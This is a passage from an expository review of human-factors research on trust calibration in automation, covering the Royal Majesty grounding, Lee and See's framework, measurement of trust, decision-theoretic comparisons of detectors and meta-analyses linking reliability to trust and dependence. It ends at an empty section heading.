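# Trust calibration in automation, and why operators may trust a less capable system more

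## What trust in automation means

Trust in automation is the attitude people take towards machines that do part of their work. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, have examined it on ships' bridges and in cockpits, process plants and cars. Their practical concern is calibration, the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. The field's main reference is *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, two engineers at the University of Iowa. It opens with cases of poor calibration, including one in which a ship's crew depended on a faulty system and another in which workers refused systems that might have helped them.

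The cruise liner Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995, with its autopilot taking the ship's position from a GPS receiver. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the receiver's antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the position from the ship's speed and heading with no correction for wind or current, and the autopilot kept steering by these estimates. The only signs of the change were a one-second series of chirps and two small abbreviations on a screen in the chart room, behind the officers' console. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the crew failed to notice the error for more than 34 hours (Lee and See give 24). Wind and sea pushed the ship westward while the map display on the bridge showed it on its track. The ship ran onto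 a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where the officers thought they were. None of the 1,509 people aboard were injured, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The officers had plenty of evidence that the display was wrong. A separate radio-navigation system, Loran-C, showed the correct position at the site of the grounding. The officers plotted the ship's position by hand every hour, but they took the coordinates from the same GPS receiver, so the plots could not reveal the error. The chief officer took a radar echo for the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes without ever sighting it; it was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck. The second officer told the captain that he had seen the next buoy when he had not, and later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported red lights where there should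 have been none, then blue and white water dead ahead, but the second officer took no action. Trust explains much of the accident, but not all of it. In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB put the officers' overreliance on automation first, but also listed poor training, design faults in the bridge system and the second officer's inaction.

Shoshana Zuboff's *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), a field study of computerisation in three paper mills and several other workplaces, describes the opposite case. Some mill operators rejected the new automated controllers, which, according to Lee and See, undermined the controllers' potential benefits. These operators had judged a boiler by its sound and the colour of the fire, and now they had numbers on a screen. Burton-Jones's *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?* quotes Zuboff on operators' "blunt mistrust of the electronic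 data", and also includes a worker's explanation that you have to know what a number actually means if you want to learn to trust the technology. The operators had a fairly good reason for distrust, since they had lost their old means of checking and did not yet have a new one.

### Definitions and where they came from

Lee and See use "automation" to mean technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. The operator is the person who supervises, uses or can override it. Trust is the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. A ship's officer who can see the coast and has deep water all round has little need to trust a GPS receiver. At night, with shoals to the west, the same officer is vulnerable to running aground and uncertain because there is no direct way of knowing whether the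 GPS position is right.

The "agent" in this definition can be a person or a machine. The idea that it could be a machine goes back to Thomas Sheridan, an engineer known for his work on supervisory control, in which a machine handles moment-to-moment control while a person sets its goals, watches it and steps in when necessary. Sheridan argued in 1975, and again with a co-author in 1984, that trust might govern relations between people and automation much as it governs relations between people. Psychologists had described trust between romantic partners as growing in stages, from predictability to dependability to faith, and in 1987 Muir proposed similar stages for trust in machines.

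The order turned out to be wrong, or at least not fixed. In later experiments by Muir and Moray, operators who had read a description of what the automation was for began with faith in it and only later judged its dependability. Lee and See conclude that trust develops from whatever information the operator gets first.

The analogy is also limited because automation has no intentions and is not aware of whether anyone trusts it. Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan tested what difference this makes in a 2000 study that Lee and See describe. Participants ran a simulated plant and could hand over control of a pump to an automatic controller, which in one condition they believed was a fellow operator. Trust fell quickly in both conditions when the controller performed badly, but it was more closely tied to the decision to hand over control when participants knew they were dealing with a machine. With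 the supposed colleague, participants delegated more when they thought others saw them as untrustworthy. So the broad pattern carries over from people to machines, but particular findings about human trust need to be tested again on automation.

### Trust and dependence

Researchers in this field still have no agreed definition of trust, as Sheridan (2019) points out in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*. Some treat it as an expectation. Others, following a much-cited 1995 paper on organisations by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, treat it as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party, which is closer to an intention. A third group treats it as the act of putting oneself at risk, or the state that results.

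Lee and See distinguish these with a framework from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, a mill operator believes that her automatic controller has held the boiler steady all month. Her trust is the attitude that grows out of such beliefs, a feeling that the controller will help her keep the plant running. She then forms the intention to switch it on, which she may or may not carry out. Switching it on is dependence, which much of the literature calls reliance.

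An operator's use of automation does not always match her trust in it. Suppose the pressure starts to climb and setting up the controller would take longer than turning a valve. The operator turns the valve, though she trusts the controller as much as she did before. If the mill then moves her into a control room where the screen is the only source of information, she may distrust every number on it and still have to work from it all day. Something like this happened in the mills Zuboff studied. *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, a 1988 review of her book in The Christian Science Monitor, describes operators whom computerisation left dependent on a machine they did not trust.

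Lee and See treat trust as an attitude rather than as use of a system because workload, time pressure and self-confidence (the operator's belief in their own ability to do the task unaided) also affect use. A researcher who defines trust as use will mistake their effects for effects of trust. The risk is greatest when researchers compare two systems. Operators may use the less capable one more because they trust it more, or just because it is quicker to switch on.

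### What trust rests on

Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information that can support trust, a division Lee and Moray introduced in 1992. Performance is what the automation does, including how reliable and predictable it has been so far. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the current use is one they intended. The three correspond roughly to ability, integrity and benevolence in studies of trust between people, except that any benevolence must be the designers' rather than the automation's.

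The Royal Majesty shows how much the three can differ. On performance, the officers had excellent reason to trust the GPS, which had served them well for three and a half years. Their knowledge of process was patchy. They knew what the two abbreviations on the receiver's screen meant, though none of them noticed the abbreviations during the voyage. The NTSB judged that they probably did not know the weakness of the alarm they relied on to warn them of bad GPS data. This alarm compared the receiver's position with the autopilot's dead reckoning and sounded if the two differed by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver had also switched to dead reckoning, both positions were calculated from the same speed and heading data, so they agreed almost perfectly.

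As for purpose, the manufacturer designed the receiver in the mid-to-late 1980s as a stand-alone device, when the satellite system was incomplete and navigating by dead reckoning was common. A fallback to dead reckoning made sense for a navigator reading the screen. On this ship, the receiver fed an autopilot whose designers had not expected a GPS unit to send anything except satellite positions. The officers could not have learned of this mismatch from three and a half years of good performance.

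People also use one kind of information to infer another. An operator who sees a controller behave well infers that its method is sound, and an operator who knows the controller's purpose predicts how well it will perform. Lee and See suggest, mostly from research on trust between people, that trust based on several kinds of information is fairly stable, while trust based on only one can collapse quickly.

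### Misuse and disuse

The usual names for the two kinds of failure come from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. "Misuse" is overreliance on automation, as on the Royal Majesty, and it can lead to poor monitoring and biased decisions. "Disuse" is rejecting automation that would have helped, as with the controllers in the paper mills.

Misuse and disuse both describe behaviour and judge it inappropriate. A bad outcome isn't enough to support that judgement. As Lee and See note, it can be right to depend on imperfect automation even though some of the results will be wrong, because the alternative may be worse or constant checking too burdensome. On the Royal Majesty, steering by GPS was sensible. The crew misused it by failing to compare it with a second instrument on the same bridge and by disregarding what the lookouts could see. Similarly, to show that the mill operators were guilty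 of disuse, one has to show that the controllers would have done better than the operators did with the skills and information they had at the time, but Lee and See mention only potential benefits.

### How researchers measure trust

The most direct way to measure trust is to ask participants to rate it on a numerical scale, either as a single judgment or in parts. Muir and Moray, for instance, asked about reliability, dependability, competence, predictability, faith and responsibility. Ratings measure the attitude itself and can separate the different grounds for it. In one of the pasteurisation-plant experiments that started this kind of research, ratings of performance followed changes in the plant's output more closely than ratings of process or purpose did.

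People's reports can still be a poor guide to their behaviour. Lee and See cite work by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but rejected the automated aids more often. Questionnaires about general attitudes to automation can also mislead. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) used one to measure "complacency potential", a readiness to trust automation too much. In one condition of their experiment, high scorers caught 53.4% of the automation's failures and low scorers caught 18.7%, although the scale's name suggests the opposite.

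Sheridan's early list of seven attributes of trust runs from statistical reliability and usefulness to familiarity and dependence. He later classed the first five as properties of the automation and the last two as properties of the user. A questionnaire that adds together items of both kinds mixes an assessment of the machine with a description of the person.

The alternative is to observe behaviour, such as how much of the time an operator leaves the automatic mode on or how often they follow the system's advice. This records what affects safety. But an operator may follow advice because it matches what they had already decided, or because they are too busy to do anything else. Neither method can replace the other, and a study that reports only usage provides weak evidence about trust.

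### Reliability and the four outcomes

Trust must also be compared with the system's capability, which in the full sense is how well the system serves the operator's goals in the conditions of use. Because this is hard to measure, most laboratory studies use reliability instead, the share of cases in which the system is right. A system that watches for an event, such as shallow water or an engine fault, is right when it gives an alarm for a real event or stays silent when there is none. It is wrong when it misses an event or gives a false alarm.

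| | Event present | Event absent |
|---|---|---|
| **System signals** | Hit | False alarm |
| **System stays silent** | Miss | Correct rejection |

A single reliability figure does not distinguish misses from false alarms. If two detectors each examine 1,000 cases, 100 of which contain the event, and each makes 50 errors, both are 95% reliable. Suppose the first makes only misses, so its alarms are always right but it overlooks half of the events. The second catches every event and makes only false alarms, which account for a third of its 150 alarms. An operator would have good reason to treat the two detectors quite differently.

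Designers and users can often trade misses for false alarms, or the reverse, by moving the threshold at which the system signals. The crew of the Royal Majesty normally set the ship's depth alarm to sound when there was less than 3 metres of water under the keel. In port they set it to zero, because it would otherwise have sounded continually in water they knew was shallow. On this voyage nobody set it back to 3 metres. At that setting, it would have sounded several times before the ship ran aground, starting perhaps 40 minutes earlier.

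## Calibration: when trust matches capability

Lee and See explain calibration with a diagram. The horizontal axis is the automation's capability, which they also label trustworthiness, and the vertical axis is the operator's trust. Trust matches capability along the diagonal. Above the diagonal, trust exceeds capability. This overtrust may lead to misuse. Below the diagonal, trust falls short of capability, which Lee and See call distrust and many later writers call undertrust. This may lead to disuse.

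On this account, a high level of trust is neither good nor bad in itself. A mill operator who barely trusts an erratic controller may be as well calibrated as a pilot who trusts an excellent autopilot almost completely. In *Trust in automated vehicles*, Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023) complain that some researchers still aim for maximum trust regardless of the technology.

### Resolution and specificity

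Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. When it is poor, large changes in the automation's capability produce only small changes in trust. People seem to differ in this respect. Lee and See cite two studies in which some participants' trust changed substantially with the automation's capability, while others' changed relatively little.

Specificity is the degree to which trust is tied to a particular function, time or situation. An operator whose trust has high functional specificity distinguishes between a system's functions and modes. She might trust a car to keep its distance on a motorway but not to stop for a pedestrian. With low functional specificity, she trusts or distrusts the car as a whole. Trust with high temporal specificity follows moment-to-moment changes in the system's capability, while trust with low temporal specificity follows only long-term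 changes.

Suppose a camera system is right in 98% of cases by day and 66% by night, and handles three-quarters of its cases by day. Overall, it is right 90% of the time. An operator who always expects 90% accuracy is well calibrated to the system as a whole but overtrusts it every night. Similarly, the Royal Majesty's officers' trust in the GPS matched its years of good service, but not its performance in the hours after the antenna cable came loose.

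Operators can hardly learn such distinctions from situations they have never encountered. Walker and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure a driver's experience by the number of distinct situations encountered rather than by hours or kilometres. They describe a road study by Beggiato and colleagues in which 15 drivers read the manual for an adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car in front, and then drove with it ten times over two months. The drivers tended to forget limitations they had read about but not encountered on the road.

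### Four systems and three operators

Imagine three operators, Ines, Karl and Mona, rate their trust in four systems on a scale from 0 to 100. Assume for the moment that a rating of 70 is right for a system that is 70% reliable.

| Reliability of system | Ines | Karl | Mona |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 74 | 40 | 70 |
| 70% | 75 | 50 | 80 |
| 80% | 75 | 60 | 90 |
| 90% | 76 | 70 | 60 |
| **Average rating** | 75 | 55 | 75 |
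| **Average distance from the diagonal** | 9.5 | 20 | 15 |

The average reliability is 75%, so Ines is extremely well calibrated on average. Her resolution is very poor, because her trust changes by only 2 points when reliability changes by 30. She overtrusts the two worse systems and undertrusts the two better ones. Karl undertrusts every system by 20 points, but he ranks them correctly and his resolution is perfect. Mona is as well calibrated on average as Ines, and she is usually closer to the diagonal than Karl, but she trusts the best system least.

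How much these errors matter depends on the decision. If each operator has to choose one of the four systems, Karl takes the best. Ines probably does too, but her preference is so slight that a slightly more convenient screen could change her mind. Mona takes the 80% system, and if she can choose only between the best and the worst, she takes the worst.

Now suppose that each operator has just one system and must decide whether to use it or work alone. All three are right 75% of the time without help, and know it. Karl always works alone, so he gets 5 fewer answers right per 100 than he would with the 80% system, and 15 fewer than with the 90% system. Mona uses the 70% system, although she would do better alone, and refuses the 90% system. Ines's ratings are all within a point of her own accuracy, so she has almost no basis for choosing.

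### Results that resemble a reversal

Mona's ratings show that she trusts a less capable system more than a more capable one. Three other kinds of result are easy to confuse with this reversal.

People may trust one of two equally capable systems more than the other, for example because its explanations are more fluent. Their trust in at least one of the systems must then be too high or too low for its capability. But they lose nothing by choosing the one they trust more, since the other is no better.

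Trust may also fail to rise when capability does, as with Ines. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* cites two studies to support the claim that a change in an aid's accuracy may not bring a corresponding change in trust or dependence. An operator like Ines undervalues the improvement but does not prefer the worse system.

People may trust a capable system and still use it badly. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, participants matched faces with the help of a recognition system that was right 95% of the time. Those who trusted it improved more than those who did not, but both groups scored below 95%. They could have reached 95% by accepting every answer, so their overrides reduced their accuracy overall.

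*Leaving money on the table* reports a related failure, in which 127 people performed a detection task with and without a diagnostic aid. With the aid, they always did worse than an optimal strategy would have, and they fell furthest short when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. Their dependence on the aid did not rise enough as the aid got better. This does not establish a reversal, because the result concerns dependence rather than trust, and because a better aid also raises the optimum, so people could fall further below it and still do better in absolute terms.

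### What counts as a match?

The example with the three operators assumed that trust ratings can be compared directly with reliability percentages, which is hard to defend. Reliability is a share of cases, whereas a trust rating records the strength of an attitude on a scale that each participant interprets in their own way. If Karl rarely gives high numbers and considers 70 great praise, he may be perfectly calibrated. The order of his ratings is more informative than their level, because whatever he means by 60 and 70, he trusts the 90% system more than the 80% one. A reversal within one person's ratings is therefore easier to establish than overtrust or undertrust.

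Averaging many questionnaire items does not remove the difficulty. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) looked for meaningful cut-off points on a nine-item scale covering a technology's competence, its benevolence, its risks and the safeguards around it. They showed 711 people a video about face recognition by the police and 227 people a video about paying by face. Everyone filled in the questionnaire and also chose one of seven phrases, from "I completely do not trust it" to "I trust it completely". In the smaller study, people who chose neighbouring phrases often had scores too similar to tell apart, so the researchers merged the seven categories into four, a scale too coarse to reveal fine resolution even in people who had it.

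Beltrão and colleagues treat moderate to high trust as desirable and complete trust as a sign of possible overtrust, but they did not measure how well either technology worked. If the police system regularly picked out the wrong people, even moderate trust in it would be overtrust. They insist on interpreting scores in context, but the essential context is the system's capability, and without it we cannot tell whether trust is calibrated.

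One way around the problem is to ask people to estimate, for example, how many of the next 100 alarms will be right, which puts their answer on the same scale as reliability. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* similarly describes calibrated trust in terms of the difference between how trustworthy a person believes a system is and how trustworthy it actually is. But a belief is not the same as trust in Lee and See's sense. For example, someone can believe that flying is safer than driving and still feel more trust in a car than in a plane.

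Researchers can also measure calibration without comparing levels of trust and capability. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* scores it as d′, a signal-detection measure of how well a person tells two kinds of case apart. This score correlated at only 0.36 with participants' answers to a trust questionnaire, so neither measure can replace the other. In Lee and See's terms, d′ looks closer to resolution than to calibration, since a person can tell cases apart well and still be too trusting or too suspicious overall.

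Walker and colleagues doubt that objective measurement should be the aim. They think researchers learn more by assessing the balance between trust and capability in a given situation. For example, they would count a driver as well calibrated if she gets ready to take over when she expects a takeover request. This approach is sensible, but researchers then have to judge how much trust was appropriate, and they may disagree.

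*Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui et al., 2025) proposes an experiment that would measure trust, dependence and capability on ratio scales. Participants sort puzzle pieces on a conveyor belt, set to a speed at which each person can sort 80% of the pieces alone. They can hand any share of the work to an automated agent that sorts 20%, 50% or 80% of its pieces in time.

Even though everything is now expressed as a percentage, equal percentages are still the wrong target. If a participant can sort 80 of every 100 pieces, and the agent sorts a fixed share of whatever it receives, the best policy with any of the three agents is to hand over only the 20 pieces the participant cannot sort. With the 80% agent, this gets 96 pieces sorted. Handing over 80 pieces to match that agent's capability would get only 84 sorted (20 by hand and 64 by the agent). The right level of reliance depends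 on its results, which vary with what the operator could do instead.

### Comparing expected losses

Decision theory offers a standard that needs no match between trust and capability. The operator should depend on the system when the expected loss from doing so is lower than the expected loss from acting alone. For a system that watches for an event, the expected loss is

(number of misses × cost of a miss) + (number of false alarms × cost of a false alarm).

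If the operator's time is valuable, its cost also belongs in the sum for any policy that uses it.

Detector A is the earlier one, which misses half of the 100 events in 1,000 cases and never gives a false alarm. We can compare it on the same cases with a new detector B, whose alarms are mostly false, and with an operator working alone.

| | Misses | False alarms | Share correct | Loss if every error costs $100 | Loss if a miss costs $1,000 and a false alarm $50 |
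|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Detector A** | 50 | 0 | 95% | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| **Detector B** | 5 | 95 | 90% | $10,000 | $9,750 |
| **Operator alone** | 20 | 90 | 89% | $11,000 | $24,500 |

When all errors are equally bad, the operator should depend on A, the more accurate detector. When misses are much worse than false alarms, she should depend on B. She should then prefer even her own judgement to A's, although A is right more often than she is. Compared with working alone, following A means 30 more misses and 90 fewer false alarms, so it is better only if a miss is less than three times as bad as a false alarm.

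She can also rely on A for only part of the task. Its alarms are always right, so she can accept those and search the other 950 cases herself. If she finds 80% of the remaining events, her usual rate, she misses 10 and raises 90 false alarms, for a loss of $14,500. That is well below her loss when she works alone, but still above B's.

If this operator trusts B more than A, her trust is in the right order, because misses are so serious in her work that B is the more capable system for her purposes. Her preference looks like a reversal only if the systems are ranked by reliability. Some apparent reversals in the laboratory may arise this way. When an experiment pays participants the same amount for every correct answer, the more reliable system is also the more capable one, so preferring B is a mistake. The mistake may be understandable if participants come from jobs where a miss is much worse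 than a false alarm.

By this standard, a wrong belief does harm only if it changes what the operator does. Consider an operator who is right 75% of the time, in a task where all errors are equally serious. If she thinks that a 90% reliable system is 97% reliable, she overtrusts it, but she is still right to use it. If she thinks that a 76% reliable system is 74% reliable, she is almost perfectly calibrated but will wrongly do the task herself, which lowers her accuracy by one percentage point. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes a framework that defines miscalibration along these lines, with overtrust as the incorrect belief that the machine will perform the task better and undertrust as the incorrect belief that it will perform worse.

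### Do well-calibrated users perform better?

Much of the interest in calibration rests on the idea that it improves performance. The arithmetic shows that it need not, so experiments are needed to test whether it does. *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?* (Merritt, Lee and colleagues, 2015) examines the association between trust calibration and performance in a task with an automated aid.

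The evidence from related studies is mixed. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* notes, citing work led by Merritt, that people's trust in automation may not predict how well they detect its failures. In the face-matching experiment, participants who trusted the system more relative to their confidence in themselves tended to improve more with it, but the correlation was moderate (0.32). Because that system was right 95% of the time, more trust in it would usually have meant better calibration too. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about people who trust a poor system too much.

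In a more clearly positive result, Caplin, Li and colleagues show that workers make better use of AI assistance when they have well-calibrated beliefs about their own abilities, meaning that when they are 90% sure of an answer, they are right 90% of the time. This avoids the scale problem, because confidence and accuracy are both probabilities. The finding also fits the decision-theoretic standard, because an operator has to compare the system with herself and can get the comparison wrong by misjudging either.

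Asking users whether their trust is well calibrated shows only whether they believe it is, because the system's performance isn't measured. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, took this approach in a survey of 342 AI users in South Korea. Each user thought of one AI system they had used and rated how far they agreed that their trust matched its performance and that they could judge when to trust it. Users who trusted their system more also reported better calibration (a standardised coefficient of 0.63), and those who reported better calibration said they relied on the system more (0.60).

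As Rehman acknowledges, the first of these associations may only mean that people who trust a system feel confident in their trust, even when it is excessive. Overtrust would then look the same as good calibration, because hardly anyone who trusts a system too much believes that they do. The answers cannot be checked either, because the survey did not record which type of system each person had chosen. The survey provides evidence about how trust, confidence in that trust and reported use are related, but not about whether explanations bring trust closer to capability.

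### Objections to calibration as a goal

One objection is that an operator whose trust always fits the record so far may never learn that a system has improved. *Trust Miscalibration Is Sometimes Necessary*, a 2021 article, argues against what it describes as a near-consensus that calibrated trust is highly desirable. Suppose an operator who is right 75% of the time has seen a system be right 70% of the time, so she stops using it. An update then raises its accuracy to 90%, but she no longer sees its output and has no reason to reconsider.

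An operator would do well to try the system occasionally, even if she currently believes she does better working alone. She can still think it is probably 70% reliable while using it on a few unimportant cases, because what she learns may outweigh the harm from the errors. She then depends on the system more than usual without trusting it more than the evidence supports. If she can watch the system's answers without following them, she doesn't need the extra dependence.

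Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, raise a more basic objection. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, in heavy fog and with a thunderstorm approaching. A decision-support tool correctly identifies the left path as shorter and recommends it, and the hiker follows the advice. The path has no trees to shelter under, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker's trust was calibrated in the usual sense, because the advice was accurate, but this had no bearing on whether to take the shorter path, wait for the fog to clear or turn back.

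Benk and Sokol see delegating a choice to a tool as only one strategy for dealing with uncertainty, alongside following rules and routines or proceeding in small steps. Calibration addresses whether the tool deserves to be trusted with the choice, but not whether delegating was a good way to decide. It also assumes that someone can tell whether the advice was correct, and that the person's goals and options are fixed. These conditions hold in what decision theorists call a small world, where people can list the possible states and consequences. In a large world they can't, and an AI system may even change what its user wants, which changes the benchmark for judging the system.

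The best reply is to keep calibration and state the decision problem in such cases more carefully. Benk and Sokol discuss two works that support this reply. A 2024 framework by Guo and colleagues defines good reliance using known utilities, rational updating and an optimal benchmark. Hullman and colleagues (2025) show that experiments on AI-assisted decisions often leave the decision problem underspecified. In the hiker's case, the tool reliably found the shortest path, but capability depends on the user's goals, and the hiker wanted to get home unhurt. The hiker should have trusted the tool's distances but not its choice of route, which is an example of functional specificity.

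Benk and Sokol answer that the decision-theoretic framework works only when the decision problem is already settled. This seems right for people who do not yet know what they want or what might happen, because there is no figure for the tool's capability in their case. But Benk and Sokol accept calibration for well-defined problems, and most of the systems in experiments on trust in automation deal with such problems. For example, when the task is to judge whether two photographs show the same person, the experimenter knows the correct answer.

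## How far trust follows performance in practice

People generally trust a more reliable system more, but the difference is often modest and varies widely between experiments. The simplest way to measure it is to give two groups the same task, with systems that differ in how often they are right, and compare the groups' ratings of trust.

### Systems that are right 70% or 90% of the time

Short (2026), in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, ran two such experiments, with 208 and 163 students. The students used snowfall forecasts to advise a school whether to close the next day, which it should do if at least 6 inches fell. Each student saw a set of ten forecasts from each of two fictitious weather services, one of which also showed the weather data behind each forecast, such as temperature and humidity. Following the forecasts led to the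 right decision 70% of the time for one group of students and 90% for the other. Students rated their trust on a six-point scale from "not at all" to "completely" before each decision, after each outcome and at the end of each set.

In these final ratings, students trusted the 90% services more, by 0.35 points in the first experiment and 0.84 in the second. The effect was less clear in the ratings during the trials. Reliability had no significant overall effect on those ratings in the first experiment, and in the second it raised them by 0.22 points before the outcome and 0.36 after it. Students probably needed time to notice the difference, because it was only one error versus three over ten forecasts, with little or no difference in the first few trials.

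The two experiments differed only in the weather data. In the first, the data always matched the forecast, even when the forecast was wrong, as if the weather had been hard to predict. In the second, the data matched the snow that actually fell, so an attentive student could in principle catch the service's miscalculations. These data halved the effect of reliability on final trust, because they raised trust in the 70% service and hardly changed trust in the 90% one.

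Short also asked students how often the forecasts had been wrong. Students with the 70% services estimated an error rate of about 32% in both experiments, close to the true 30%. Students with the 90% services estimated 16% and 18%, well above the true 10%. They recognized that their services were good but underestimated their accuracy, so the two groups' estimates differed by only 14 to 16 points, while the true error rates differed by 20.

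Behaviour differed even less. Students followed the 90% services about 90% of the time and the 70% services 82% to 85% of the time. Short regards 82% to 85% as too high because, in Short's view, people should depend on a system about as often as it is right. But a student who has only a 70% service's forecast to go on does best by following it every time, which makes 70% of her decisions right. If she followed a random 70% of the forecasts and did the opposite on the rest, only 58% of her decisions would be right (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Departing from the forecast helps only if she has some idea which forecasts are wrong.

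Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, tested the same two levels of reliability on professionals. Twenty-two US Army drone operators each spent an hour in a flight simulator searching for a high-value target. As they searched, an automated system alerted them to possible armoured personnel carriers, and they had to confirm or deny each sighting. The share of false alerts was 10% for half of the operators and 30% for the other half.

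The groups did not differ on two standard trust questionnaires. Based on earlier work, the researchers had expected an effect of about 1 standard deviation, but it was below 0.2. They still conclude that accuracy is a key factor in trust, for two reasons. Operators with the better system agreed more strongly with a single statement that, when uncertain, they believed the system rather than themselves. And in a statistical model that accounted for fatigue, the group with the better system had higher trust, especially among the most tired operators.

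This is weak support. Anyone who tests enough single statements will find one that differs, and the fatigue model divided 22 people into six cells, an average of fewer than four per cell. The null result is also weak. The pandemic cut recruitment from a planned 34 people to 22, and with 11 per group, a standard test would miss a fairly large effect of 0.7 standard deviations about two times in three. Trust may also have mattered little in this task, because the operators had to verify every alert.

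Short describes four other experiments that varied both a system's reliability and how much it revealed about its workings. Trust rose with reliability in three of them, in line with the general pattern. The exception was a 2017 study by Kaltenbach and Dolgov, in which participants ran a simulated coffee factory with an aid that was either 65% or 95% reliable.

### The average effect

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, give a better idea of the typical effect. For *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011) found 29 empirical studies of trust in robots, of which 10 supplied usable correlations and 11 usable experimental comparisons. They divided the possible influences on trust into those related to the robot, the person and the environment.

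| Influence on trust | Average correlation with trust |
|---|---|
| **All factors together** | 0.26 |
| **All characteristics of the robot** | 0.24 |
| **The robot's performance** | 0.34 |
| **Characteristics of the person** | 0.09 |
| **Characteristics of the environment** | 0.11 |

Performance here includes reliability, false alarm rate and failure rate. Its correlation with trust, 0.34, is moderate by the usual conventions, while the correlations for characteristics of the person and the environment were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In the experiments, the average effect of all factors was 0.71 standard deviations. This average includes the effects of changing other things, such as the robot's appearance or the task, although people sometimes quote it as the effect of reliability.

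Hancock and colleagues warn that their results come from few studies and could change. They also left out studies of decision aids because, unlike robots, aids do not move about and act on the world. A later update, *Evolving Trust in Robots*, keeps the three groups of influences and adds factors within them. Schaefer and colleagues (2016), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation*, extended the method to automation in general, using 30 studies that compared groups or conditions and 16 that reported correlations. According to Wilson and colleagues, this analysis again found that the automation's capability and behaviour mattered more than users' demographics or cognitive traits. Only users' feelings about the automation, such as their confidence in it, had an effect of similar size, which is unsurprising because confidence in a system is very close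 to trust in it.

### What ten points of reliability are worth

A correlation has no units, so how much more people will trust a system that is ten percentage points more reliable depends on how far apart the systems in the original studies were. Suppose each study compared two groups of equal size, one with a 70% reliable system and one with a 90% reliable system. A correlation of 0.34 then corresponds to a difference of about 0.72 standard deviations in trust. If trust rises in a straight line with reliability, a ten-point increase raises trust by half of that, or 0.36 standard deviations.

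A randomly chosen user of a 90% reliable system will report higher trust than a randomly chosen user of an 80% reliable system about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if reliability made no difference. If the systems in the original studies were 50 points apart in reliability, a ten-point gap corresponds to a difference in trust of only about 0.14 standard deviations, and the 60% falls to 54%.

The remaining 40% or so of pairs are not reversals, because nobody in them has judged both systems. The user of the worse system may simply be more trusting, or a more generous rater. Such differences between people are large. In Short's first experiment, reliability and the weather data together explained 6% of the variation in final trust, while stable differences between students explained another 35%. In the second experiment, the figures were 12% and 32%.

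An apparent reversal in a small experiment may be due to chance. If the true effect of ten points is 0.36 standard deviations, the worse system will get the higher average trust rating about one time in five with 11 people per group, and about one time in 200 with 100 people per group. Having each person rate both systems also makes a chance reversal less likely, because people who tend to give high ratings then raise both averages.

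### Trust and dependence across people

Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed the evidence in *The relationship of trust and dependence* and found that the correlation between how much people trust a system and how much they depend on it was quite low. Patton's (2023) dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, also reviews this question and puts the weighted average correlation at 0.15, which means that differences in trust account for about 2% of the differences in dependence.

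The individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. The highest came from an experiment with six participants and the lowest from one with 18, so both are weak evidence. But correlations vary in larger samples too. An experiment with 360 participants found a correlation of 0.30 when the automation did less of the work and 0.09 when it did more.

Trust and dependence can both follow a system's reliability closely even when they are not closely correlated across people. Most of these correlations compare people who were using the same system, so they reflect differences in personality, skill and use of the rating scale, not differences in the system's capability. Even if everyone trusts and uses an aid more after it improves, the person who trusts it most may not be the one who uses it most, perhaps because she is good at the task and seldom needs help.

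In the six studies Patton reviewed that varied reliability, trust and dependence tended to rise and fall with it. In one of them, changing what participants believed about the system's reliability was enough to produce this effect. Patton and Wickens add that reliability raised trust ratings about twice as fast as it raised dependence. Short's results are roughly in line with this. As a share of the whole scale, final trust rose by 7 percentage points in the first experiment and 17 in the second, while how often students followed the forecasts rose by about 5 and 8 points. The comparison is rough because trust ratings and percentages of decisions are different kinds of quantity.

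*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), another meta-analysis, estimates how quickly dependence rises as an aid becomes more reliable. It combined 22 studies in which people did two tasks at once, with an imperfect aid for one of them. When an aid was ten points more reliable, people followed it without checking in about 6 more cases out of 100. In studies that recorded only whether people's answers agreed with the aid's, agreement rose by about 8 cases out of 100. Schuler notes that the second figure is harder to interpret. People who can see the right answer for themselves will agree more often with a better aid because it is right more often, whether or not they depend on it.

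Dependence may rise more slowly than trust partly because workload also affects dependence. Short cites work by Ku and colleagues (2025) in which trust predicted dependence better when workload was low. Patton's review of workload was inconclusive because only three usable studies had varied it and their results conflicted.

Usage figures are therefore a poor substitute for trust ratings, and a reversal in the ratings may have little effect on what people do.

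### Does trust collapse below some level?

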